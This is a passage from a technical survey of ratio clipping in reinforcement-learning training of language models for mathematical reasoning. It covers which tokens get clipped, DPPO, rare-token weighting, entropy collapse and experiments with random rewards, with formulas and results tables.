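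In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Zihe Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two upper limits on the ratio. At 1.2, clipping mostly affected connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often open a sentence and change the argument's direction. At 1.28, it affected far fewer tokens, most often "is", "the" and the comma. They infer that the tighter limit restricts how the model structures an argument, while the looser one mainly steadies the wording of sentences.

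Zheng Liu, Mengjie Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*, sorted clipped tokens by the entropy of their positions. Tokens clipped at the lower limit were often low-entropy, mostly formatting and fragments of code. Tokens clipped at the upper limit were often high-entropy, including words that steer the reasoning. Clipping at the upper limit became more frequent as entropy rose, even with that limit at 1.28.

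The arithmetic above explains part of this last pattern. At a low-entropy position, one token usually holds most of the probability. A token with probability above 0.78 cannot reach an upper limit of 1.28, so the clip can only stop it at the lower limit. But a token at 0.99 reaches the lower limit only after its logit falls by 3.26, while an unlikely token needs a fall of only about 0.22. Many of the low-entropy tokens stopped there may therefore be unlikely tokens that the model sampled, rather than the dominant ones.

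The lists conflict in two places. Zihe Liu and colleagues found that function words replaced connectives among the tokens clipped at a limit of 1.28, but Qi and colleagues found "Wait", "Since" and "Instead" among the tokens clipped at the same limit. Zheng Liu and colleagues associate formatting with the lower limit and reasoning words with the upper, but Qi and colleagues list formula markers at both limits and "However" and "Thus" at the lower one.

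Differences between training runs could explain some of this, but the way the groups counted is also a problem. A common word can top a frequency list even if the clip rarely stops it. Suppose a batch contains "the" 4,000 times and "Wait" 50 times, and the clip stops 0.2% of the occurrences of "the" and 10% of those of "Wait". The count is then eight for "the" and five for "Wait", although the clip is fifty times more likely to stop any given "Wait". Showing that clipping targets a kind of word requires dividing the count by how often the word occurs, and the lists published by Qi and colleagues include neither these rates nor the raw counts.

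Clipped tokens are also rare, which adds to the difficulty. Zihe Liu and colleagues report that the share of tokens clipped in their base models was about 0.003, or three in a 1,000-token answer. Qi and colleagues' list for correct answers includes "spiral", "feasible" and "inconsistency", which are not among the most common words in mathematics. They may be on the list because of a handful of occurrences, perhaps in answers to a single problem.

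The shift that Zihe Liu and colleagues report could also arise because they don't separate clipped tokens in correct answers from those in failed ones. If their counts include the lower clip, raising the upper limit would reduce the number of clipped tokens in correct answers only, so words from failed answers would make up a larger share of the tokens still clipped. Function words are prominent in the failed-answer list from Qi and colleagues, so the mix could shift towards "is" and "the" even if the upper clip kept affecting the same kinds of words.

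A word's identity is a poor guide to its probability. Zheng Liu and colleagues found many words that occur at both high-entropy and low-entropy positions, sometimes with only a small change in form. For example, "the" can be nearly certain in the middle of a stock phrase but have a 2% probability where "a" was more likely. Clipping depends on the probability of each occurrence, so a clipped "the" is not necessarily a trivial token.

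Zheng Liu and colleagues built their method, HAPO, on the entropy pattern. It sets the boundary between low and high entropy at the 80th percentile and scales each position's entropy to a value *h* between −1 and 1. Below the boundary the lower width grows from 0.2 to as much as 0.4, so that training can suppress formatting tokens further. Above it the upper width grows from 0.28 to as much as 0.56:

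$$\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2\,(1-h)\ \text{ for } h\le 0,\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28\,(1+h)\ \text{ for } h>0$$

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this change alone raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from DAPO's 46.97 to 48.02. The full method, which also changes sampling temperature and advantages, reached 50.04. The gain from clipping is modest, and because both widths changed together, it's unclear whether it came from formatting tokens or reasoning words.

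### Measuring the change in the whole distribution

Qi and colleagues object to the ratio itself. The theory behind trust regions limits how far the model's whole next-token distribution moves. The total variation distance, which measures that movement, equals half the average distance of the ratio from 1:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\text{old}}\big[\,|r_t - 1|\,\big]$$

The clip compares |*r* − 1| with ε only for the token the model sampled. It therefore uses a single draw instead of an average, and single draws vary greatly when the vocabulary is large.

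In the paper's example, training raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, and lowers another's from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.808. With limits at 0.8 and 1.2, clipping blocks further increases to the first token in a correct answer but allows further decreases to the second in a failed one. Yet the first probability changed by about 0.01, while the second changed by 0.19.

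A single draw can give a poor estimate of how much the policy has changed, as the rare token shows. Assume that the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion to make room for it. In 9,999 of 10,000 visits, the old policy samples one of those other tokens, with a ratio of 0.990, and |*r* − 1| is 0.0099. In the remaining visit it samples the rare token, and |*r* − 1| is 99. That one visit contributes half the average of |*r* − 1|. The true total variation distance is 0.0099, so almost every draw gives a reasonable estimate of the change. The clip stops the rare token on the one draw whose estimate is thousands of times too large.

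Their replacement is divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO). It keeps the clip's dependence on the sign of the advantage, but substitutes a divergence *D* for the ratio's distance from 1. A token loses its gradient if

$$\big(A>0,\ r>1,\ D>\delta\big)\quad\text{or}\quad\big(A<0,\ r<1,\ D>\delta\big)$$

where δ is a fixed threshold. Computing *D* over the full vocabulary would take too much memory, so the main version treats the distribution as having only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. Total variation is then simply the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A second version uses the KL divergence between the two-outcome distributions. Tracking the twenty most probable tokens separately gave similar results.

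The next table compares how far each rule lets a token's probability move, using the thresholds from most of Qi and colleagues' large runs.

| Old probability | Ratio clip, 0.2 each side | DPPO, total variation, δ = 0.2 | DPPO, KL, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.21 | almost 0 to 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.66 to 0.90 |
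| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.92 to almost 1 |

Both versions of DPPO give rare tokens far more room than ratio clipping does, but only the KL version is noticeably stricter with common ones. With a total-variation limit of 0.2, DPPO is never stricter than a clip of 0.2, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so a change of more than 0.2 is always a change of more than 20%. It allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that Qi and colleagues use to illustrate the danger. Their GRPO baseline had a slightly wider upper limit of 1.27, which makes DPPO stricter only for tokens that start between about 0.74 and 0.80 and rise to nearly 1. Any gain the total-variation version made over GRPO must therefore have come almost entirely from loosening the rule.

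The theory supports measuring total variation, but it does not determine the threshold δ, which must be chosen by trial, like ε. At a total variation distance of 0.2 and an answer length of 1,000 tokens, the quadratic bound from the same line of theory allows an error of about 80,000 on a reward of at most 1.

Qi and colleagues tested the loosening directly with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They kept GRPO's clip, with widths of 0.2 and 0.28, but removed it for every token whose old probability was below 0.1. Training became substantially faster. They then removed one limit at a time for those rare tokens:

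- Without the upper limit, entropy stayed high but training gained little speed.
- Without the lower limit, the model learned much faster at first, then got worse as its entropy collapsed.
- Without either limit, training was both fast and stable.

In this experiment, the early gain in speed came from the lower clip, which stops rare tokens from contributing to the update in failed answers. Most arguments for protecting rare tokens concern the upper clip, which does the same in correct answers.

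In a separate test, Qi and colleagues examined which updates make training unstable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Training collapsed without any clip. It stayed stable when they blocked only the updates to tokens in failed answers where the token's probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. A looser cut-off of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse.

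The result is good evidence that large falls in the probability of tokens the model once favoured are dangerous. It is weaker evidence against the ratio clip, which already stops all of these tokens. A probability that has fallen by 0.5 has lost at least half its value, so its ratio is 0.5 or less, well below the limit of 0.8. The source of the old probabilities also mattered in this test. Some training systems recompute them with the training software instead of keeping those from the software that generated the answers. Training collapsed when the ratio clip used recomputed values, and also when Qi and colleagues made the same change to DPPO.

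The larger comparison covered five setups with eight- and thirty-billion-parameter models, trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems. DPPO improved faster than GRPO with the wider upper limit and ended with better results on competition problems in all five, and GRPO collapsed in one. On an open-ended writing task with a learned reward model, a four-billion-parameter model trained with DPPO won 80.9% of comparisons after adjustment for length. The same model won 77.1% when trained with GRPO and 59.4% before training.

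DPPO performed strongly in Qi and colleagues' own tests, but those tests don't establish why it works. When they varied the clip widths for GRPO, they changed only the upper one and kept the lower at 0.2. Their large runs also did not include GRPO with both limits removed for rare tokens, a simple change that had worked well with the small model. Until someone runs that comparison, it remains possible that much of DPPO's advantage comes from leaving rare tokens unclipped, not from measuring divergence.

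### Whether rare tokens deserve the room

Loosening the clip for rare tokens helps only if the updates it lets through are worth having. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, argues that they are. For an unclipped token with weight *w* = *rA*, the absolute gradients on all the logits add up to

$$2\,|w|\,(1-p)$$

Half of a token's gradient falls on its own logit, and the other half is spread over the logits of the other tokens. A token with probability 0.01 has a gradient almost ten times that of a token with probability 0.9 and the same weight. In one intermediate step of a DAPO run, low-probability tokens accounted for most of the total gradient, although the model sampled few of them.

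To find out which changes improved accuracy, the team combined the models from before and after training. The untrained model wrote an answer token by token, and the trained model sampled a replacement whenever it gave the chosen token a much lower log-probability than the untrained model did. Replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy on competition problems, while choosing positions by entropy or KL divergence required more replacements. The tokens whose probability rose most during training were rare before it and still fairly rare afterwards.

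The team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers sampled without the least probable tokens. At each position, the sampler kept only the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Performance dropped substantially, and stricter filters lowered it further.

This experiment shows that rare tokens matter to training as a whole, but not that each one should get a large update. The filter also makes the answers in a group more alike, which leaves less to compare, and the answers no longer come from the distribution that the training objective assumes. The gradient formula doesn't settle which rare tokens should get large updates either, because the gradient is equally large whether a rare token is a mistake or an insight.

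*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on mistakes within correct answers. These can be slips that the model later repairs, detours, or stray words, and GRPO reinforces them along with the sound steps. The researchers had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, mark local errors in correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base during the first 50 updates. It marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint. This establishes that training rewards errors, but not that rare tokens are usually wrong, because the counts cover whole erroneous passages, which can include common tokens too.

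Lou and colleagues do not claim that they are. They regard a rare token as suspicious mainly where the model was confident of something else. Their method, TACO, gives each sampled token a risk score, which simplifies to

$$s = -\ln p - H - \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where *H* is the entropy at that position and α, between 0 and 1, sets the threshold. The score is positive when the token is much more surprising than a typical draw there. In correct answers TACO then multiplies the advantage by 1 − λ(1 − e^(−s)), where λ limits the reduction. Tokens with a score of zero or below keep full credit, and failed answers do not change.

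Across eight reasoning benchmarks, GRPO with a wider upper limit averaged 28.6 with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 40.6 with Qwen3-4B-Base. TACO raised these averages to 31.8 and 43.8, while an older method that reduces the weight of rare tokens everywhere reached 29.6 and 41.7. Rarity alone therefore helps identify which updates to weaken, and also considering the model's confidence at that position seems to help more.

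Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, also reduce the weight of tokens the model was unsure of, on the grounds that very large gradients lead to solutions that generalise poorly. On logic puzzles, the score of a three-billion-parameter model rose from 0.42 under GRPO to 0.63, and average accuracy on questions that require tools rose from 13.8% to 27.3%. But the weight multiplies the ratio before clipping. A weight of 0.8 turns a ratio of 1.2 into 0.96, so the upper clip no longer stops the token, while the lower clip stops it sooner in a failed answer. The method therefore changes both how strongly rare tokens count and which of them the clip stops, and the gains could come from either change.

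The Qwen Pilot Team reports improving on DAPO by doing the opposite and giving low-probability tokens more weight. The groups used different baselines and each tested its own method, so both results could be correct. Some rare tokens may well start a productive line of reasoning while others are mistakes, and a rule can improve training by favouring the first kind or by reducing the weight of the second.

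A token with probability 0.01 can be one of a hundred equally likely continuations, where the entropy is 4.6, or the 1% alternative to a token at 99%, where the entropy is 0.06. With α at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, TACO gives the first token full credit and the second about 55%. The ratio clip stops both tokens at the same probabilities, 0.012 in a correct answer and 0.008 in a failed one.

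## How the two limits move entropy

When a language model trains on right-or-wrong rewards, its entropy usually drops within a few hundred updates and then stays near zero, which is called entropy collapse. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. After 800 updates the shares were 94% and 93%, so accuracy improved very little in the last two-thirds of training. Collapse may do more harm than reducing variety, since *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links deeper collapse to worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

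Cui and colleagues found that one curve fits the relation between accuracy *R* and entropy *H* in all these runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. The highest accuracy the curve allows is *b* − *a*, reached at zero entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. However, all the runs used a clip width of 0.2, so the curve cannot separate the entropy loss caused by the rewards from the loss caused by clipping.

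### What the reward does by itself

The effect of the reward is easiest to see under the natural policy gradient, an idealised update that measures step size by the change in probabilities instead of the change in parameters. For a small step of size η, the entropy at one position changes by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ln p(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

where *a* ranges over the possible next tokens. The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the likely token is the better choice, with advantages of +0.1 and −0.9, the covariance is +0.20 and entropy falls. If the unlikely token is better, the advantages are −0.1 and +0.9, the covariance is −0.20 and entropy rises. The formula for the ordinary policy gradient has *pA* in place of *A*, and the intuition is the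 same.

Cui and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch and no clipped objective, treating each whole answer as a single action. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, both large early on and smaller later. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was larger for easy problems, where the answers that the model favours are usually right. Rewards can therefore cause entropy to collapse without clipping.

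A small number of tokens account for much of the covariance. At the first training step, the average token in a batch contributed 0.003, while the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. Cui and colleagues built two methods that target these high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov drops a random selection of them from the update, and KL-Cov penalises the policy for moving away from the old policy on the tokens with the highest covariance. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6 with GRPO, 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 45.8, 50.3 and 52.2. Entropy stayed more than ten times higher under KL-Cov than under GRPO, but the KL-Cov objective also omits the ratio clip for every token, which can raise entropy too.

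### Adding the clip to the formula

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the clip's share. Their result is easier to read with a shorthand for how surprising a token is compared with the average draw at its position:

$$s(a) = -\ln p(a) - H$$

TACO's risk score, from the previous section, is this quantity minus a constant. Under the natural policy gradient, the entropy at a position changes by

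$$\Delta H \approx \eta\,d\,\Big(-\operatorname{Cov}(\ln p, A)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|A|\,s\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,A\,s\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{up}}\big]\Big)$$

The factor *d* is how often the old policy reaches the position. The averages are over tokens drawn from the current policy. **1**_low equals 1 for tokens that the lower clip stops and 0 for all others, and **1**_up does the same for the upper clip.

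The first term is the covariance from Cui and colleagues. The other two terms are the effects of the pushes the clip removed, with their signs reversed. If rewards are random, advantages are unrelated to the tokens and the covariance is zero, so to first order any change in entropy comes from the clip.

Whether each clip raises or lowers entropy depends on the sign of *s*, which is positive when the token's probability is below e^(−*H*). If the stopped tokens are that unlikely, the lower clip raises entropy and the upper clip lowers it.

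### A three-token example

Suppose the old policy gives three tokens the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Training changes the probability of the second token, and the other two share the remaining probability in their old proportions.

| Middle token's probability | Ratio | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.268 |
| 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.325 |
| 0.08 (old policy) | 1.00 | 0.375 |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.419 |
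| 0.12 | 1.50 | 0.459 |

Suppose updates on other answers have raised the middle token's probability to 0.10. If the token occurs in a rewarded answer, the next update would raise its probability to 0.12 and add 0.040 to the entropy, but the upper clip prevents this because the ratio is already above 1.2. If the token occurs in a penalised answer, no clip applies, and the update lowers its probability back to 0.08 and reduces the entropy by 0.044. Under random rewards, both cases are equally likely, so their effects would roughly cancel without the clip. Because the upper clip blocks only the increase, entropy falls on average.

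The lower clip has the opposite effect. At a probability of 0.06, the ratio is 0.75, so the clip blocks a further decrease to 0.04, which would have lowered entropy by 0.057. It still allows an increase back to 0.08, which raises entropy by 0.050.

An upper clip on the dominant token would be an exception to this pattern. It would protect entropy, because raising that token's probability lowers entropy. But a token at 0.90 cannot reach the upper limit and is far from the lower one, so nearly all the tokens clipped at such a position are unlikely ones.

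When no token dominates, each limit can have the opposite effect on entropy. If two tokens start with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and the first rises to 0.75, its ratio is 1.25 and the upper clip stops it from rising further. A rise to 0.80 would have cut the entropy from 0.56 to 0.50, so the upper clip keeps entropy higher in this case.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a compatible result by a different argument. If every token's ratio stayed between the two limits, the new entropy at a position would be between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high times the old one. Raising the upper limit therefore lets entropy grow more, while lowering the lower limit lets it shrink more. With both ε values at 0.2, entropy could fall by at most 20% per batch, and ten such drops would leave about 11% of the original. In practice, clipping does not guarantee these bounds, because it acts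 only on sampled tokens and an update can push a ratio past the limit.

### How often one token dominates

Park and colleagues measured how concentrated Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's token probabilities were during training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table gives the share of positions where the most likely token has at least the stated probability.

| Training step | At least 0.7 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.99 |
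|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| 120 | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| 240 | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| 360 | 97% | 92% | 86% |

Larger models look similar before this kind of training. At the 0.9 threshold, the share was 85% to 92% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on five question sets, and 66% to 82% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The proof requires the top token's probability to reach a threshold that depends on vocabulary size, because many tiny probabilities can add up to a lot of entropy. For 150,000 tokens and clip widths of 0.2, that threshold is about 0.987. The last column is therefore more relevant than the 0.9 column, and it covers 63% of positions at the start.

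The proof is also narrow because it assumes one earlier update at the position, made after the model sampled the dominant token. Under the ordinary policy gradient, such an update barely changes any probability. It could push a rare token past a limit only if the step were so large that it could multiply a sampled rare token's probability more than a thousandfold. At realistic step sizes, the theorem's inequalities therefore hold only because clipping has no effect. The natural-gradient version does cover realistic clipping, because a moderate update on the dominant token can move all the others past a limit.

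The table counts all positions, but clipping is concentrated at unusual ones. Qi and colleagues found that stopped tokens are often at high-entropy positions, which are the least likely to have a dominant token. However, the sign holds as long as the stopped token's probability is below e^(−*H*), which is 0.22 at an entropy of 1.5. Qi and colleagues put the typical stopped token below 0.15 under the old policy, so the signs probably hold at many of these positions too, though nobody has reported the share directly.

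Park and colleagues also trained a model with random initial weights, whose next-token probabilities are close to uniform. They used random rewards and had to cut the clip widths to 0.02, because clipping almost never happened at 0.2. Over 30 passes through the data, entropy varied by only about 0.00005, whether both clips were on or just one. The formula also predicts almost no change, since *s* is zero for every token of a uniform distribution. This is a weak test, though, because small changes of any kind hardly affect entropy near its maximum. A model with two or three likely next tokens at most positions would test the sign reversal properly.

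### Runs with random rewards

The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, giving each answer a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss, with three seeds per setting. Narrowing the lower width raised entropy, and narrowing the upper width lowered it. With the upper clip off and the lower width at 0.2, entropy rose.

Entropy fell when both clip widths were 0.2, so the upper clip has the larger effect on entropy. This may be because, as described earlier, rare tokens start closer to the upper limit than to the lower one, and the upper clip removes stronger updates than the lower clip does.

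With equal upper and lower clip widths, entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models, and when the rewards came from a biased coin flip or a normal distribution. Adding a weak KL penalty did not change the direction in which either clip moved entropy.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, saw the same net effect in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained it on random rewards, entropy fell steadily with the clip at 0.2 and rose without clipping. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. Researchers disagree about whether such runs improve accuracy.

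Without clipping, entropy rises even though the first-order formula predicts no change. Chen and colleagues trace this to a second-order effect of noise. Suppose there are two tokens, one with probability 0.95, and noise moves that token's logit up or down by 1 with equal chance. Its probability becomes 0.981 or 0.875, and the entropy goes from 0.199 to either 0.094 or 0.377, which average 0.236. If the token starts at 0.60, the same moves reduce the average entropy from 0.673 to 0.573. With two tokens, noise of this size raises average entropy when the more likely token's probability is above 0.824 and lowers it otherwise. Language models are above that threshold at most positions, so random rewards tend to raise entropy slightly, and entropy falls only if clipping more than offsets that rise.

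### A matched test with the real optimiser

In a full training run, changing the clip at one step changes all later data. Park and colleagues avoided this by comparing copies of one model over a single update. They used true rewards and AdamW, the optimiser that most real runs use.

The experiment started from saved copies of Qwen2.5-3B at steps 120, 240 and 360 of three runs, one with both clips, one without the upper clip and one without the lower clip. With two stored batches for each copy, this gave 18 starting points and about 397,000 response tokens. Each starting point first received one ordinary update, which the clip could not affect. The full training state, including the optimiser's running averages and the random-number state, was then duplicated so that the second update could be made in four versions, with no clip, with the lower clip only, with the upper clip only, and with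 both. The entropy of all four resulting models was measured on the same text.

| Update rule | Effect of lower clip (thousandths) | Effect of upper clip (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, other clip off | +0.54 | −1.57 |
| AdamW, other clip on | +0.64 | −1.48 |
| Formula, natural policy gradient | +0.62 | −1.06 |
| Formula, ordinary policy gradient | +0.07 | −0.17 |

The signs agree in every row. This agreement is the best evidence that the clip causes the shifts in entropy, because nothing else differed between the copies. It also extends the result beyond the theory's simplified model, which gives every token at every position its own parameter. In a real network all positions share parameters, so an update that changes one token's probability also changes many others. The two formula rows leave out the learning rate, so only their signs and the balance between the two clips can be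 compared with the AdamW rows.

Together the two clips lowered entropy by 0.00094 in one update. This is a small change, but these runs make sixteen updates per batch, and clipping can act on all but the first. Lambert gives one to four updates per batch as usual, so the effect in a typical run may well be weaker. The published values are averages over the 18 starting points, reported without a measure of spread.

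A token-level measurement by another group is consistent with this. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) estimated how much each token's update changes entropy, in GRPO runs with eight updates per batch. Updates to tokens at the upper limit tended to raise entropy, so blocking them lowers it. Updates to tokens at the lower limit tended to reduce entropy, so blocking them has the opposite effect.

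### Runs with true rewards

When Park and colleagues rewarded correct answers, removing the upper clip still kept entropy higher than in the standard run, and removing the lower clip made it lower. This held for both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. But in the Qwen runs, entropy fell over training even without the upper clip, whereas under random rewards it had risen. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to training suppressing wrong lines of reasoning. The covariance term also predicts the fall, because it is positive whenever the model's more likely choices are also the better ones. Removing the upper clip slows the fall but does not remove its main cause.

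To see whether the extra entropy is useful, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics and sampled 32 answers to each test problem. They report mean accuracy (mean@32) and coverage, the share of problems solved at least once (pass@32). The two can differ widely. For example, a model that always solves four out of ten problems and never solves the rest scores 40% on both, while a model that solves each of eight problems half the time and never solves the other two has the same mean@32 but a pass@32 close to 80%.

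The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three training runs.

| Setting | Pass@32 (%) | Mean@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both clips at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No upper clip | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |
| No lower clip | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |

Without the upper clip, the model solved more problems at least once, but a single answer was no more likely to be right. The gain of 5.0 points in pass@32 is about 2.3 times its standard error if the runs are independent, which is not significant at the 5% level with only three runs per setting. The loss of 3.3 points without the lower clip is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

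The results also differ between benchmarks. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, removing the upper clip raised pass@32 from 26.3% to 38.2%, which is three or four more problems out of 30. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, pass@32 fell from 88.3% to 85.7%, and the standard deviation across runs rose from 1.2 to 11.3 points. A spread that wide on 500 problems suggests that at least one run went badly wrong. The standard deviation was similarly large without the lower clip, at 14.4 points. Both limits may therefore still help keep training stable, as they did in the earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

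Park and colleagues also trained the three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 15 combinations of clipping widths, ranging from 0.2 to 0.3 for the upper limit and 0.1 to 0.3 for the lower. Settings with higher entropy tended to have higher pass@32 by all four correlation measures they tried, while mean@32 showed no clear trend with entropy. The rise in pass@32 is partly expected, because a model that varies its answers more makes more distinct attempts in 32 samples. The rise doesn't prove that the model learned new methods.

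Adjusting the clip widths can control entropy without adding a term to the objective. Cui and colleagues tested the standard alternative, a bonus for high entropy, and found that a coefficient of 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable but did not beat the other baselines. Some clip widths also make entropy explode. In the grid of 15, this happened at every upper width when the lower width was 0.1, but never when the lower width was 0.15.

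If reaching a given accuracy always required the same loss of entropy, as the curve from Cui and colleagues implies, the settings in the grid that ended with more entropy should have ended with lower mean accuracy. They did not do so consistently. Cui and colleagues also saw no relation between entropy and performance once they controlled entropy directly. The ceiling in their curve may therefore apply only to runs with a particular clip, although no one has refitted the curve at other clip widths. Park and colleagues trained only models of at most eight billion parameters, so it is also unknown whether the balance between the two clips is the same in much larger models.

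## Whether clipping teaches anything when rewards are random

Park and colleagues found that clipping can make a model more predictable even when rewards are random. This does not necessarily make the model more accurate. However, some models score much higher on mathematics tests after training on random rewards, and researchers disagree about whether clipping is the reason.

### What remains when the rewards cancel out

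Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem and coin tosses give them rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The advantages are then +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite tosses are equally likely and reverse every sign, so each answer's advantage is zero on average, whether it is right or wrong. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradient without clipping is also zero on average.

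The clip breaks this symmetry because it depends on the sign of the advantage. Take a token whose ratio has risen to 1.25 through updates on other answers. If its advantage is +1, the upper clip removes the push. If its advantage is −1, the push stays, with a multiplier of −1.25. The average multiplier is −0.625, which pulls the probability back down. At a ratio of 0.75 the average is +0.375, which pulls it back up. Writing *b* for the clipping bias,

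$$\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{clipped}}] = \mathbb{E}[g_{\text{unclipped}}] + b = b$$

When rewards are random, the average policy gradient therefore comes entirely from the clipping bias. This holds exactly only if training uses each answer for one update per batch. If training reuses the same answers, a token's ratio already reflects the random reward its answer received, so the average gradient without clipping is no longer exactly zero.

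A model can change even when its average update is zero, because each run gets its own sequence of random rewards and can drift a long way. Noise can also change average behaviour through second-order effects, as it does when entropy rises in unclipped runs. An improvement under random rewards could therefore come from clipping, from noise, or from another part of the procedure, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

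### How the upper clip could strengthen habits

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. They attribute the gain from random rewards to a clipping bias that amplifies behaviour the model favoured before this training.

The argument starts from the upper limit. A token stays in range while its new probability is at most (1 + ε) times the old one, which means that

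$$p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{old}} \le \varepsilon\, p_{\text{old}}$$

The increase that clipping allows in a token's probability is proportional to its old probability. With ε = 0.2, a token at 0.50 can gain up to 0.10, while one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002.

This inequality limits how much a token's probability can rise, but doesn't cause the rise. The lower clip sets a matching limit on falls, so the token at 0.50 can also lose 0.10. However, rare tokens reach the upper limit first, and after that rewards stop raising their probability while penalties still lower it. The most likely tokens never reach the upper limit, so every reward they happen to get still counts. The lower clip has a weaker, opposite effect. On balance, probability should move from rare tokens to tokens that were already likely, which fits the fall in entropy.

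Whether that helps depends on the model's habits. For Qwen2.5-Math, the relevant habit is reasoning in the style of program code. Suppose a model writes 60% of its answers in that style and gets 60% of those right, but only 30% of the rest. Its accuracy is 48%. If training raises the share of code-style answers to 90%, accuracy rises to 57%, even though the rewards did not depend on correctness.

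If this account is right, models with less useful habits should gain less. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, notes that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. It also notes that the Qwen gains largely vanished on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is harder to explain if the Qwen models had shifted to a generally better way of reasoning.

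Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. *Spurious Rewards* used a prompt without the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to such details. A model that only learned the expected format during training would appear to have improved at mathematics.

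### The objection that the clip does too little

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings but restored the instruction to box the answer. They report that GRPO usually clips fewer than 1% of tokens. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share never exceeded 0.2% and averaged about 0.1%, or about four tokens in a 4,096-token answer.

They then derived a bound on how much the clip can matter. For one answer with advantage *A*, they compared two sums:

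$$N = \sum_t r_t A, \qquad C = \sum_{t:\ r_t > 1+\varepsilon} (1+\varepsilon - r_t)\,A$$

*N* is the answer's contribution to the objective without clipping, and *C* is the correction from capping high ratios. With the settings Chen and colleagues used in their runs, the average size of *N* is at least 17 times that of *C*. They conclude that the upper clip provides no meaningful learning signal.

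Their experiments also suggest that the clip did not cause the gains under random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without the clip, and some runs with the clip got worse. They also tried clip widths of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some of these runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 at either width.

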